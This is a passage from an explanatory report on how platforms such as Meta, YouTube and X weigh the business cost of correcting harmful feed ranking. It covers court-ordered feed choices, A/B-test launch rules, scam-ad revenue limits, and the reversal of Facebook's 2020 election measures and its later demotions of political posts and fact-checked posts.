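Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, though it still plans to contest the finding in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026), dated 10 March, upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. In May the group reported that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine only whether the lower courts applied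 the law correctly. If Meta wins, Dutch users may be returned to the old design, which people in the rest of the EU still have.

The Dutch interface has therefore changed, but the alternative may still be less convenient to use. The appeal court did not consider the complaint about missing functions because Bits of Freedom had not attached a specific claim to it. YouTube users have to give up more for the alternative, according to *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, sent to the Belgian regulator in March. EDRi found that users can get recommendations without profiling only by switching off their YouTube history and losing the record of what they have watched. YouTube doesn't mention the alternative on the screens for setting up an account.

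Even the regulator doesn't know how many people use these feeds. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research that would cover, among other things, how often users switch to them. Switching also doesn't necessarily reduce harm. Facebook's chronological feed had more untrustworthy material than the ranked one in 2020, and people who leave X's ranked feed still follow the accounts it led them to.

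### Telling the feed what to show

Older buttons only let people reject videos one at a time, but newer controls let them ask for a subject before it appears. TikTok introduced sliders for broad topics in 2025. In December of that year, Instagram began showing some users a list of the interests it had inferred from the short videos, called Reels, that they watched, and let them add or remove topics. In February 2026, Meta's text network Threads began letting people adjust their feed for three days by posting a request in their own words, addressed to "Dear Algo".

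With written requests, users could ask for things that no button covers. The football fan from the earlier example could ask for match reports and tactical analysis but no quarrels about referees, whereas pressing "Not interested" might remove football altogether. But the feed may not follow a written request closely. An audit would have to check how much of the unwanted material disappears, whether it also disappears from the suggestions beside a video, and how soon it returns. If a request expires after three days, the user has to keep making the same choice, which is the weakness the Amsterdam court found in Meta's feed setting.

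### Choice and the default

The best argument for controls is that people want different things from the same feed. One fan enjoys quarrelling about referees and another regrets it, but demoting these quarrels across the platform would treat both fans alike. Facebook's staff worried that penalising anger would also make legitimate protest harder to find. A control avoids this by letting each user decide. The Amsterdam court regarded that choice as part of people's freedom to gather information.

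This argument assumes that people end up with the feed they prefer. The evidence on YouTube's buttons suggests that many users don't, since 44% did not know about the most effective one. X does better because its chronological feed is a tab at the top of the screen, and about a quarter of the people who joined the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had been using it. These volunteers may have been unusually interested in feed settings, but a visible option can evidently attract more than a handful of users. The other three quarters may have preferred the ranked feed or simply stayed on the feed X gave them.

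An operator could tell these explanations apart by making the chronological feed the default for randomly chosen new users and giving both groups an equally visible way to switch. If most of those users switch to the ranked feed, they probably want ranking. If most people in both groups keep the feed they started with, the popularity of the usual default doesn't prove that users chose it.

Changing a default isn't enough if the feature it turns on is weak, as TikTok's prompt was. Personal settings also can't prevent some harms. A viewer who loves flat-Earth videos has no reason to press "Not interested". People also tailor their posts to the feed that most of their audience sees. As long as most football fans stay on a default that favours replies, the commentator will do better with arguments about referees than with match reports, even among followers who would rather read about the match.

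## Working out what a correction costs the business

Optional controls cost an operator little because few people use them. Changing everyone's feed can cost far more, so the operator will want to estimate the cost before launching a change. Suppose it wants its users to see fewer quarrels about referees and proposes cutting the weight on replies from 5 to 4. It would A/B test this change like any other, and whether the change launched would depend heavily on the rules for interpreting the result.

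### From test result to launch decision

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules used at Spotify, the music streaming service, which sort metrics into four kinds. Success metrics are what the change is meant to improve, such as minutes of music played. Guardrail metrics may get worse, but only within a set margin. If the change promotes music, one guardrail might be minutes of podcasts played. Deterioration metrics, such as the share of users whose app crashes, must not get significantly worse. Quality metrics check the experiment itself, for example whether the two groups are the right size. A change is recommended for launch only if it improves at least one success metric and keeps every guardrail metric within its margin.

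Under rules like these, the team that wants to cut the weight on replies would first name its metrics. Its success metric might be the share of surveyed users who say their feed upset them, and its guardrails would include sessions and time spent. After a week or two, analysts would check that the experiment had run properly, see whether the survey answers had improved, and compare each guardrail metric with its margin.

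To pass the guardrail test, a change must be shown not to reduce a metric by more than a set limit. Suppose time spent may fall by no more than 0.1%, and the test finds a fall of 0.05%, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.12% to a rise of 0.02%. The best estimate is well within the limit, but the change still fails because the true fall could be as large as 0.12%. A larger test would narrow the range and might show that the change is within the limit.

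Operators have a good reason to be strict about small losses of use. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with specialists from 15 platforms, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. If a hundred launches each reduced use by 0.1%, the total loss would be nearly 10%, though nobody had decided to accept a loss that large.

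Managers make the final decision, and they consider drawbacks and benefits that the metrics don't capture. The people who can refuse a launch vary. At Facebook they have included the chief executive, who would not remove the downstream prediction broadly if that materially reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI). In Meta's advertising business, safety staff have asked colleagues responsible for growth whether they objected.

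Measurement continues after the launch. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that platforms often set team goals for six to twelve months and check them against a holdout. A team that launches a costly correction may therefore see the loss again when managers review its results. The goals can include content quality as well as usage, so a team's incentives depend partly on which goals its managers set.

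### Why a session count outweighs a survey

Suppose the test of the new reply weight has 10 million people in each group. The operator counts sessions for all of them, but only one in a thousand answers the survey, so there are 10,000 answers per group. With the same 5% threshold and 80% chance of detection as before, the smallest effect a simple comparison can detect is √(15.7 ÷ n) standard deviations, where n is the number of people measured in each group. That is about 0.001 standard deviations for sessions and 0.04 for the survey.

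The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. This test's survey would probably miss an improvement of that size, but the test would reliably detect a loss of sessions one-twentieth as large. Even if the correction worked, managers would then be comparing a precisely measured loss with "no significant improvement".

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook document that calls measures of users' sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". In 2018 the company surveyed 100,000 people to compare its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) ranking with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being. If a change that large made no detectable difference, a small correction is unlikely to make one.

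A narrower question can help. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it was possible to reduce teenagers' unwanted contact with strangers but quite difficult to raise their general well-being. Predicting the answers of people who weren't surveyed can also help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But predicted answers are a rough proxy for real ones. One platform reported that the correlation between them was typically only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

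### What a 0.2% loss is worth

Meta (2026) reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025. If revenue moves in proportion to use, a correction that reduces use by 0.2% would cost 0.002 × $201 billion, or about $400 million a year. Someone who spends an hour a day on Meta's apps would spend about seven seconds less. Meta's expenses would hardly change, so most of the loss would come out of its operating profit of about $83 billion, reducing it by roughly 0.5%.

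Revenue may not fall in proportion to time spent, however, because the operator can make up for some of the lost advertising slots. The effect on revenue also depends on whose time is lost, because advertisers pay much more to reach an adult in the United States than one in India. Teenagers may bring in little money now but could remain users for decades. A Meta document from 2024 called acquiring them "mission critical to the success of Instagram", according to Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies.

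The $400 million figure also leaves out the cost of doing nothing. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta recorded a $2.4 billion legal charge in the second quarter of 2026, equal to about six years of the 0.2% loss. Some of that charge may not relate to its feeds. An A/B test can't include lawsuits because they tend to arrive years after the launch decisions that led to them.

### Fifty million hours a day

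Facebook once gave up far more than 0.2% of use. In the last three months of 2017, before it announced the MSI ranking, it began showing people fewer viral videos. Facebook (2018) told investors that it had reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its 1.40 billion daily users. The BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* put the reduction at about 5% of total time. If revenue fell in proportion, a 5% loss would be about $10 billion a year at Meta's 2025 revenue.

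Yet Facebook's results for the quarter were better than expected. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* said that the company had reported a large rise in revenue per advertisement and that the drop in engagement was not meaningful. Zuckerberg argued that encouraging connections between people would strengthen the business in the long term.

The correction may have cost Facebook money despite the good results. Facebook had 14% more daily users than a year earlier and was earning more from each advertisement, so it might have beaten expectations even if the change had cost it a great deal. In the United States and Canada, the number of daily users fell for the first time, though the change may not have caused this. To find out what the videos would have earned, Facebook would have needed to compare its other users with a holdout group that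 still saw them, and it published no such comparison. It also had a commercial motive for the change, because users were posting less.

### The limit on lost scam revenue

Meta's work against fraudulent advertising provides the most explicit price on record for a correction. Meta selects advertisements much as it selects posts, and people who click on a scam are likely to see more scams because the system treats the click as a sign of interest. Reuters obtained internal documents about the problem and reported on them in November and December 2025, in articles collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* page.

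According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. "We have specific revenue guardrails", the team's manager wrote. The limit was about $135 million out of $90 billion, and it included revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers.

Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements it thought carried the most legal risk. If Meta lost a dollar of revenue for each dollar of advertising it blocked, $135 million would have allowed the team to remove less than 4% of these advertisements. The team could probably have removed more, since another advertiser would usually have bought the empty slot, perhaps for less. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, and according to one document, the income from the riskiest advertisements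 almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

Other documents show how Meta staff applied this reasoning. In May 2025 they found that 800 accounts running Chinese advertisements had produced $28 million of prohibited advertising in a month. Most of the spending came from accounts that had special protection through Meta's partner agencies. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, but first wanted to confirm that growth staff would not object.

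Meta also tried a cheaper correction. It banned advertisers only when its software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it made suspected advertisers below that threshold pay more to win an advertising auction. The higher price discouraged some scammers and made up for part of the lost revenue. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said tests had shown fewer reports of scams and a slight fall in advertising revenue.

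Stone said that the documents gave a selective view, and that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But a projection can restrict a team much as a rule would if the team's manager treats it as one. Stone also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That is some evidence that the harm fell, but people may also have given up on reporting. According to a 2023 document, Meta was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

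### Private accounts for teenagers

Documents from the lawsuits over teenagers' safety describe a trade-off measured in users instead of dollars. In 2020 Meta considered making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. Its policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended the change, according to LegalReader. The growth team expected Instagram to lose 1.5 million teenage users as a result, according to Tech Oversight's summary of a court brief unsealed in November 2025.

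Meta also estimated the setting's benefit, according to the plaintiffs' brief quoted in After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*. It expected the setting to prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages, but shelved the plan.

On these figures, private accounts would have prevented 3.6 unwanted interactions a day for every user lost. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad it is for a teenager to get an unwanted message from a stranger. A company that sets a limit on how many users a change may lose can apply it without judging how bad those messages are.

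In March 2021 Meta launched a weaker version for new users under 16. The sign-up page preselected a private account but let them easily switch to a public one. Stone told the Washington Post that eight out of ten young people had accepted the private setting in tests (Anchorage Daily News, *As Meta chased younger users for Facebook and Instagram*, 2023). The growth team's forecast could still be right. Private accounts make it harder for new users to find people they know, so some could accept the setting and later lose interest in the app.

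Meta made all teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default in 2024. Instagram had 2 billion daily users by July 2026, so the business evidently withstood the change, though Meta hasn't published how many teenagers it lost. According to Meta, 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have kept the restrictions on their accounts. However, users that age need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, so the figure isn't a good measure of how many want them.

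The plaintiffs chose which passages to quote, and the published extracts don't explain how Meta made either estimate. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified in August 2026 that there were "no silver bullets" and that the company had to do many things that add up (Michigan Public, 2026). He also defended Take a Break, a feature that reminds people to close the app, saying that "most teens didn't want it" but Instagram had gone ahead anyway (The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

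Take a Break is weak evidence of what Meta is willing to give up, because very few teenagers used the feature until the company made it their default setting (Fortune, 2026). Defaults can greatly change both a feature's benefit and its cost to the company. In an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

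### What a two-week test misses

All of these costs are estimates, and a short test can show a loss when the long-term effect is a gain. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only the notifications it considered relevant. Time spent fell at first, as one would expect. An internal Meta presentation from 2020, cited by PPC Land, also linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. But after more than a year of the experiment, these users were spending more time on Facebook than the control group. They may have learned that the notifications were worth opening.

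Meta (2022) similarly reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, concentrating on those most likely to change what a user did, and saw no decline in engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes another reduction, after which people clicked on a larger share of the notifications they received. This is weaker evidence, since the share would rise whenever a company stopped sending notifications that people ignored.

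The two workshop papers collect other experiments in which the first result was misleading or incomplete:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Above the holdout after three months |
| Facebook removes several quality measures from some users' ranking | Views of posts up about 0.4% after a month | Lower activity after two years |
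| Bing deliberately worsens its search results | People put more effort into refining their searches | They come back less often |
| Facebook gives some users a mostly chronological feed (2018) | Time spent down 3% after ten days | Still falling when the test ended |

In the Bing experiment, the extra searching could have been mistaken for engagement, but people were only repeating searches that had failed. In Facebook's chronological test, the early figure understated the loss. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and years later they were still seeing about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. Cutting a harmful kind of post may eventually bring in enough business to offset the initial loss, but there is little evidence that giving up personalised ranking would.

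Short tests can pick up lost viewing time, which shows up almost at once, but they miss slower effects, partly because people seldom quit in the week their feed gets worse or return in the week it improves. Participants in a workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues said that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect grows smoothly, a two-week test would capture about 28% of it.

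Suppose that demoting clickbait immediately reduces use by 0.4% but eventually adds 0.6% by keeping more people on the service. (Both figures are invented.) After two weeks, only 28% of the gain would have appeared, so a test would show a net loss of about 0.23%, which at Meta's size would look like $460 million a year. The gain would offset the loss after about seven weeks, and use would eventually be 0.2% higher, worth $400 million a year. A team that relied on the two-week result would therefore reject a profitable correction.

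A short test also overrepresents very active users, because it leaves out people who don't open the app during the test. Someone who is tired of clickbait and looks at Facebook once a month would probably be left out, although a better feed might bring them back more often.

Still, most early losses don't turn into gains. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought such reversals were rare and overrepresented in the published literature because they are more interesting. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the one after two months 95% of the time. Researchers at Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a significant result had become significant in the opposite direction.

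The participants did name changes to content quality as one of the exceptions, and many corrections are of this kind. The record may also understate how often losses reverse. Teams usually stop a test when it shows a large loss, so nobody learns whether use would have recovered. To find out, an operator would have to let a few promising corrections run for months after they have failed the usual test.

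### Three views of the incentive

People who have seen this evidence disagree about whether a company can afford to correct its recommender. Some think profit and correction conflict, because the operator earns money from attention, harmful material attracts attention or brings in revenue directly, and managers answer to shareholders. If they are right, we should expect operators to make corrections that cost nothing, such as Facebook's change to the "angry" reaction, and to limit or delay expensive ones until a penalty costs more than the correction.

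The scam documents fit this view well. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue, and decided to do so only where lawmakers insisted. In Taiwan, staff calculated that fines for disobeying a new law would exceed Meta's total profits there, and the company rushed to comply. Stone denied that Meta acts only when forced, and said verification works best alongside other measures with more impact.

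The private-account plan can also be explained as a conflict between profit and correction. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, told Congress in 2023 that executives knew Instagram was causing harm and chose not to make meaningful changes, Fortune (2026) reports. Meta argued in its opening at the 2026 trial that it has a responsibility to act on its own and to work with teenagers and parents. The fall of 50 million hours a day is harder to explain as such a conflict, unless Facebook expected the lost time to help it keep its users.

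Zuckerberg's description suggests that correcting a feed is profitable in the long run. On this view, people eventually notice that a feed is wasting their time and use it less, so a patient company should correct it without being told to. Long experiments should then show early losses turning into gains, as they did for notifications and tabloid videos. Most platforms in the 2024 workshop gave substantial weight to measures of quality, and participants generally believed that many of these measures helped keep users. Stone made a similar argument about scams, saying that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them.

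Whether a correction pays for itself probably depends on whether the people who see harmful material dislike it enough to leave. Clickbait annoys almost everyone who clicks on it, but someone who enjoys flat-Earth videos has no such complaint, and a scam may ruin one person while thousands of others scroll past it. Private accounts are a particularly hard case for the view that corrections pay for themselves in the long run, because the growth team expected the correction itself to drive users away.

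Competition may also keep a company from correcting its system. If Instagram limits teenagers to two hours a day and TikTok doesn't, some of them will switch to TikTok when they reach the limit. Each company might be willing to correct its system if the others had to do the same. The table shows one company's gain or loss in an invented example, in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

| | Rival corrects | Rival does not |
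|---|---|---|
| **Company corrects** | −1 | −4 |
| **Company does not** | +1 | −2 |

If both companies correct their systems, each loses 1 because people spend less time on either app. A company that corrects alone loses 4, and its rival gains 3 of that. Any company that doesn't correct also loses 2 through lawsuits and damaged trust. Whatever its rival does, each company is 2 better off leaving its system alone. But if both do so, each loses 2 instead of the 1 it would lose if both corrected.

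On this view, companies would resist correcting their systems alone but accept, or even ask for, common rules. Meta's settlement with the US states in August 2026 fits this view, since about 30% of the payment depends on rivals adopting the same measures and making a similar payment (So, 2026, *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*). That month, a New Mexico judge accepted part of the argument, finding that restricting autoplay and endless scrolling for Meta alone could harm its viability. But a company might also call for common rules to delay its own correction or to burden its competitors, so the request is weak evidence of what it would do if its competitors agreed. Operators could measure the effect of competition by testing the same correction in countries where the main rival is available and in countries where it is blocked.

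Fear of rivals is a poor explanation for Meta's decision on scam advertisers. Google, its main competitor for online advertising, announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Consultants hired by Meta found that TikTok was also stricter with Chinese advertisers. Meta's policy staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, but the company postponed the announcement and then cancelled it.

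## Keeping a correction in place: what was reversed and why

Meta cancelled universal advertiser verification before launch, and it has also withdrawn corrections that were already running. Four of these can be followed in the public record: the emergency measures around the 2020 US election, the reduction of political posts that began in 2021, the demotion of posts that American fact-checkers rated false, and the preference for friends' posts that Facebook introduced in 2018.

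### The emergency measures of 2020

Before the election, Facebook's civic integrity team prepared 63 "break the glass" measures in case false claims or calls for violence overwhelmed the company's usual safeguards. The best known relied on "news ecosystem quality", or NEQ, a secret score that Facebook gave publishers based on signals about their journalism. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the score normally had little influence on the feed. After the vote, staff showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the count were going viral, and he agreed to give the score more weight. This made CNN, NPR and The New York Times more visible and hyperpartisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible.

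A leaked draft memo by staff of the January 6th Select Committee (2023), which investigated the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, gives dates for 12 of the measures. The table shows eight of them.

| Measure | Launched (2020) | Withdrawn (2020) | Restored (2021) | Ended again (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote publishers with high NEQ scores, demote those with low ones | 7 Nov | 1–10 Dec | 13 Jan | 16 Feb |
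| Demote posts matching keywords for false election claims | 5 Nov | 30 Nov | 6 Jan, for new claims | 30 Jan |
| Demote users who repeatedly posted misinformation | 5 Nov | 2–3 Dec | 14 Jan | 29 Jan |
| Demote posts in proportion to their predicted chance of breaking rules on violence or hate speech | 20–26 Oct | 2–3 Dec | After 6 Jan | 25 Jan |
| Demote probable hate speech at 50% confidence | 5 Nov | Threshold raised to 70% on 9 Dec | 6 Jan | Kept |
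| Demote political videos from news pages with low scores | 12 Oct | Kept | – | – |
| Stop suggesting political groups | 20 Oct | Kept | – | – |
| Stop suggesting groups less than 21 days old | 4 Oct | Kept | – | – |

Under the proportional demotion, a post that the classifier rated 5% likely to break the rules lost 5% of its distribution. Jackson, who co-wrote the memo, says internal messages suggest that this worked very well. It also slightly reduced the reach of many posts that broke no rules.

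Outsiders have measured the effects of the NEQ change only indirectly. Talaga and colleagues cite a study of browsing by 1.3 million American desktop users. It found that daily visits to low-quality publishers fell, but their month-to-month traffic hardly changed. This is plausible, since the change ran at full strength for less than four weeks.

Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, told reporters there had "never been a plan to make these permanent". In a New York Times story that the Deccan Herald reprinted, a Facebook spokesman confirmed the December rollback and called the NEQ change a temporary step against inaccurate claims about the election.

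Facebook gave a fuller defence in 2021. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen wrote that the measures were for spikes in activity that the company's normal systems might not handle. Some of them automatically removed posts at lower confidence than usual. Facebook turned some off gradually as reports returned to earlier levels, and left many in place until the inauguration. This defence is a good argument for withdrawing the automatic removals, since a lower threshold catches more innocent posts and that harm is easier to justify in a crisis. It is a weaker argument for withdrawing the NEQ change, which reordered news without removing any. The memo's dates show that the NEQ change was off from 10 December to 13 January, a period that included the attack on the Capitol.

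Facebook withdrew the measures once its figures for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels. But the measures may have caused the fall, in which case the lower figures were not a reason to withdraw them. To find out whether they had, Facebook would have needed to A/B test the withdrawal. It reduced the NEQ change in steps, to 75%, 50% and then 25%. If those percentages were shares of users, Facebook had a comparison between users with and without the change, but it has not published one.

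Facebook also got little warning from the incitement figures about the "Stop the Steal" groups, which organised around the false claim that Trump had won. According to the memo, there were 321 of these groups by the end of November, and Facebook had acted against 43. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the civic integrity team, proposed a working group on posts that denied the election result. By his account, Rosen refused because studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action". On 2 December the company announced that it would split up Chakrabarti's team. The next day the company's leaders discussed a senator's request to keep the measures until Georgia's runoff on 5 January, but they thought the measures were meant for national events.

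Three measures ended early by mistake, including a freeze on comments in groups where many comments were hateful or violent. The company chose not to restore them, partly because the error was "not likely to be obvious". Nobody can say whether any of this affected what happened on 6 January. Trump and cable television were spreading the same claims, and Rosen argues that responsibility lies with those who broke the law and those who incited them.

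### Less politics for everyone

After the attack, Facebook tried a broader correction. Zuckerberg told investors on 27 January 2021 that people didn't want "politics and fighting to take over their experience". The company began testing this correction the next month, according to *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a post that Meta kept updating until 2025.

Facebook said its August 2021 tests on political posts put "less emphasis" on predicted comments and shares, but it had gone further, according to an internal document on these predictions: "We take away all weight by which we uprank a post". The Wall Street Journal obtained the document, and Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes it. The change led people to use Facebook less, and the company accepted the loss. For a similar change in April 2020, Zuckerberg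 had refused to accept any material loss in the company's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric.

Late in 2021, Zuckerberg and Meta's board, tired of accusations of bias and censorship, went further. They chose the most drastic option available and had posts on "sensitive" topics demoted as far as possible, according to the opening of the Journal's article, which Election Law Blog reproduces. Engagement with CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. Publishers that Facebook rated highly lost more views than outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell. The share of surveyed Americans who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at about 60%.

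The demotion worked by subject, so it treated a careful report on a new law the same as an invented quotation from a senator. Established news organisations cover such subjects every day and had the most to lose. An internal presentation had warned that most users wanted the same amount of civic content or more, and that they disliked the divisiveness and misinformation in it. Zuckerberg ended the strongest version by late June 2022. In July the company adopted the milder version worldwide, giving less weight to comments and shares.

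Politics fell from 6% of feed views around the 2020 election to less than 3%, according to documents quoted by Social Media Today. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because people post more about politics during an election. Talaga and colleagues measured a 78% fall in reactions to news, which is better evidence because it continued long after the campaign. The table gives their estimates for a typical outlet.

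| Period | Average reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| April 2020 – March 2021 | 2,397 |
| July 2021 – April 2022 | 1,793 |
| April – October 2022 | 1,185 |
| October 2022 – June 2023 | 845 |
| June 2023 – April 2024 | 520 |
| April – December 2024 | 633 |
| December 2024 – February 2025 | 1,193 |

News organisations did not post less over these years, and reactions to 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League, went up. Ranking is therefore the most likely explanation, though reactions are only a proxy for views.

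Talaga and colleagues also found that low-quality outlets lost the most, which seems to contradict the Journal's documents. But the documents cover the months when demotion was strongest, while the study compares the low point with an election peak, when low-quality outlets drew the most reactions per post and so had more to lose.

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would recommend political posts again. Zuckerberg said that people had once asked for less politics because it stressed them, but "it feels like we're in a new era now" and users were asking for it back (quoted in Donnelly, *Meta’s Content Policy Reversal Makes Almost No Difference for News Pubs*). He also named recent elections as a catalyst (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*). Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* (2025) now allows political content in "Groups You Should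 Join", the list from which Facebook had removed political groups in October 2020, so Meta has apparently also reversed a measure that had stayed in place for years after that year's election.

Reactions to news nearly doubled around this time, but only for low- and medium-quality outlets. The study's best estimate for the start of the rise is 9 December, a month before the announcement, and its data end in mid-February. The election and the new administration may therefore account for part of the rise. Later in 2025, Sherwood News' *Facebook's News Feed takes a right turn* described a four-month recovery by right-wing news sites. Donnelly found that publishers had not received the extra traffic they hoped for. Both findings can be true because people can react to a post without visiting the site.

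### The end of fact-check demotions

On the day Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, it also told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation, according to an internal document described in Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. Until then, a classifier had predicted how likely a fact-checker was to call a post false, using signals such as comments from people who didn't believe it. Facebook sent likely falsehoods to the fact-checkers and demoted the posts they rated false. For a time it also demoted posts still awaiting a verdict, but Zuckerberg told Congress in August 2024 that this had stopped.

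The company's own analyses had found that the classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. Zuckerberg justified the change by calling fact-checkers politically biased. Another criticism is that fact-checkers did too little to matter, and Psych of Tech's *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* cites an estimate of 302 American fact-checks in January 2020. But software matched each verdict to other copies of the claim, and Facebook labelled about 180 million pieces of content in 2020, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

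A working paper led by researchers at Sciences Po supports the programme. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* reports that one of the researchers worked as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP and collected data on 944 hoaxes. The hoaxes that AFP checked spread less afterwards than similar ones it left alone. AFP left some alone because it could not find definitive evidence, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Reducing exposure does not necessarily change beliefs, either. Beliefs stayed the same in the 2020 experiment that removed posts from untrustworthy sources, though UTS points out that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day.

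There is little evidence of what has happened since. The researchers who ran that experiment warn that exposure "could increase considerably", but this is a forecast. Meta's replacement, Community Notes, lets users attach corrections to posts. The notes reduce resharing but typically appear after a post has gone viral, and Meta's Oversight Board judged them an inadequate substitute in March 2026. According to Indicator's *Tools and tips round-up*, a reporter found 95 Facebook pages, with 7.7 million followers between them, that regularly posted made-up headlines, and Meta removed 81 of them. Nobody had counted such pages before, so the number doesn't show an increase.

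Researchers could run a better test by comparing how far the same hoax spreads in countries with and without the demotion. Meta still pays fact-checkers outside the United States and has renewed many of their contracts to the end of 2026.

### Friends' posts and the arrival of TikTok

Facebook never announced an end to the preference for friends in its 2018 objective. Yet by January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content. Short videos by strangers, which Meta calls Reels, had taken over much of the rest. The percentages come from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the government's claim that Meta holds a monopoly.

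The judge lists several causes besides TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018. Faster phone networks made video practical, and better AI could find a suitable clip among millions. People had moved their conversations to group chats and become reluctant to post publicly. Their friend lists were also out of date, full of people they had once met at a summer camp or a party. Meta responded to TikTok by adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021.

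To measure the effect of Reels, Instagram withheld it from a control group. People who had Reels spent 48% more time in the app and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Removing Reels would therefore have reduced time in the app by about a third (1 − 1/1.48 = 32%). Facebook had accepted a loss of about 5% when it cut back viral videos in late 2017. Reels carried fewer advertisements and cost Meta revenue in the short term, which suggests that the company was mainly trying to stop people from leaving for TikTok.

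In surveys, users say they want more posts from friends. Facebook tried showing some people 20% more of these posts and others 20% fewer, and time spent barely changed in either group. The judge took this as evidence that people don't really want them. But the result also means Facebook could have shown people somewhat more of them without losing viewing time. It could not have gone much further, because friends were posting less. An internal presentation on Instagram included the warning, "We are running out of [friends and family] inventory to show our users."

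Meta had an interest in stressing competition, since that was its defence in the case. But the time shares and experiments come from its internal records, and the government could challenge them at trial. The ruling doesn't address whether watching Reels made people feel better or worse.

This correction could fade even if no one changed the weights. A formula can still favour a friend's photo over a publisher's article while users spend most of their time on a different tab, watching videos from strangers. Someone who checked only the 2018 weights would have missed the change.

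### Sorting the causes

Companies rarely give lost engagement as the reason for reversing a correction, but it can lead them to weaken one before launch. In 2020 Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted those posts, which reduced sessions. Roose and colleagues report that staff then applied a weaker demotion to a larger set of posts, which left more objectionable material in the feed but did not reduce sessions, and the company approved that version. According to Jackson, Facebook also ended some measures on groups after a study found that they reduced group growth too much for the harm they prevented.

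For the 2020 election, however, congressional investigators found that advocates of bold action met political objections more often than explicitly commercial ones, according to Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*. Employees told Roose and colleagues that policy staff restricted a demotion of "hate bait", posts that draw hateful comments, because it would mostly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen denied this. He said the tool could punish publishers for their followers' comments, or let opponents sabotage a page by filling it with abuse.

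Each cause should leave different evidence.

| Cause | What an observer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Planned end | A date or condition written before launch, and harm that stays low afterwards |
| Measure worked badly | Results showing little benefit or damage to the wrong posts, usually followed by a replacement |
| Lost engagement | A fall in sessions, then a weaker version that restores them |
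| Competition | A rival's growth, with similar changes at other companies |
| Political pressure | A change soon after an election or threat, limited to the country where the pressure arose |
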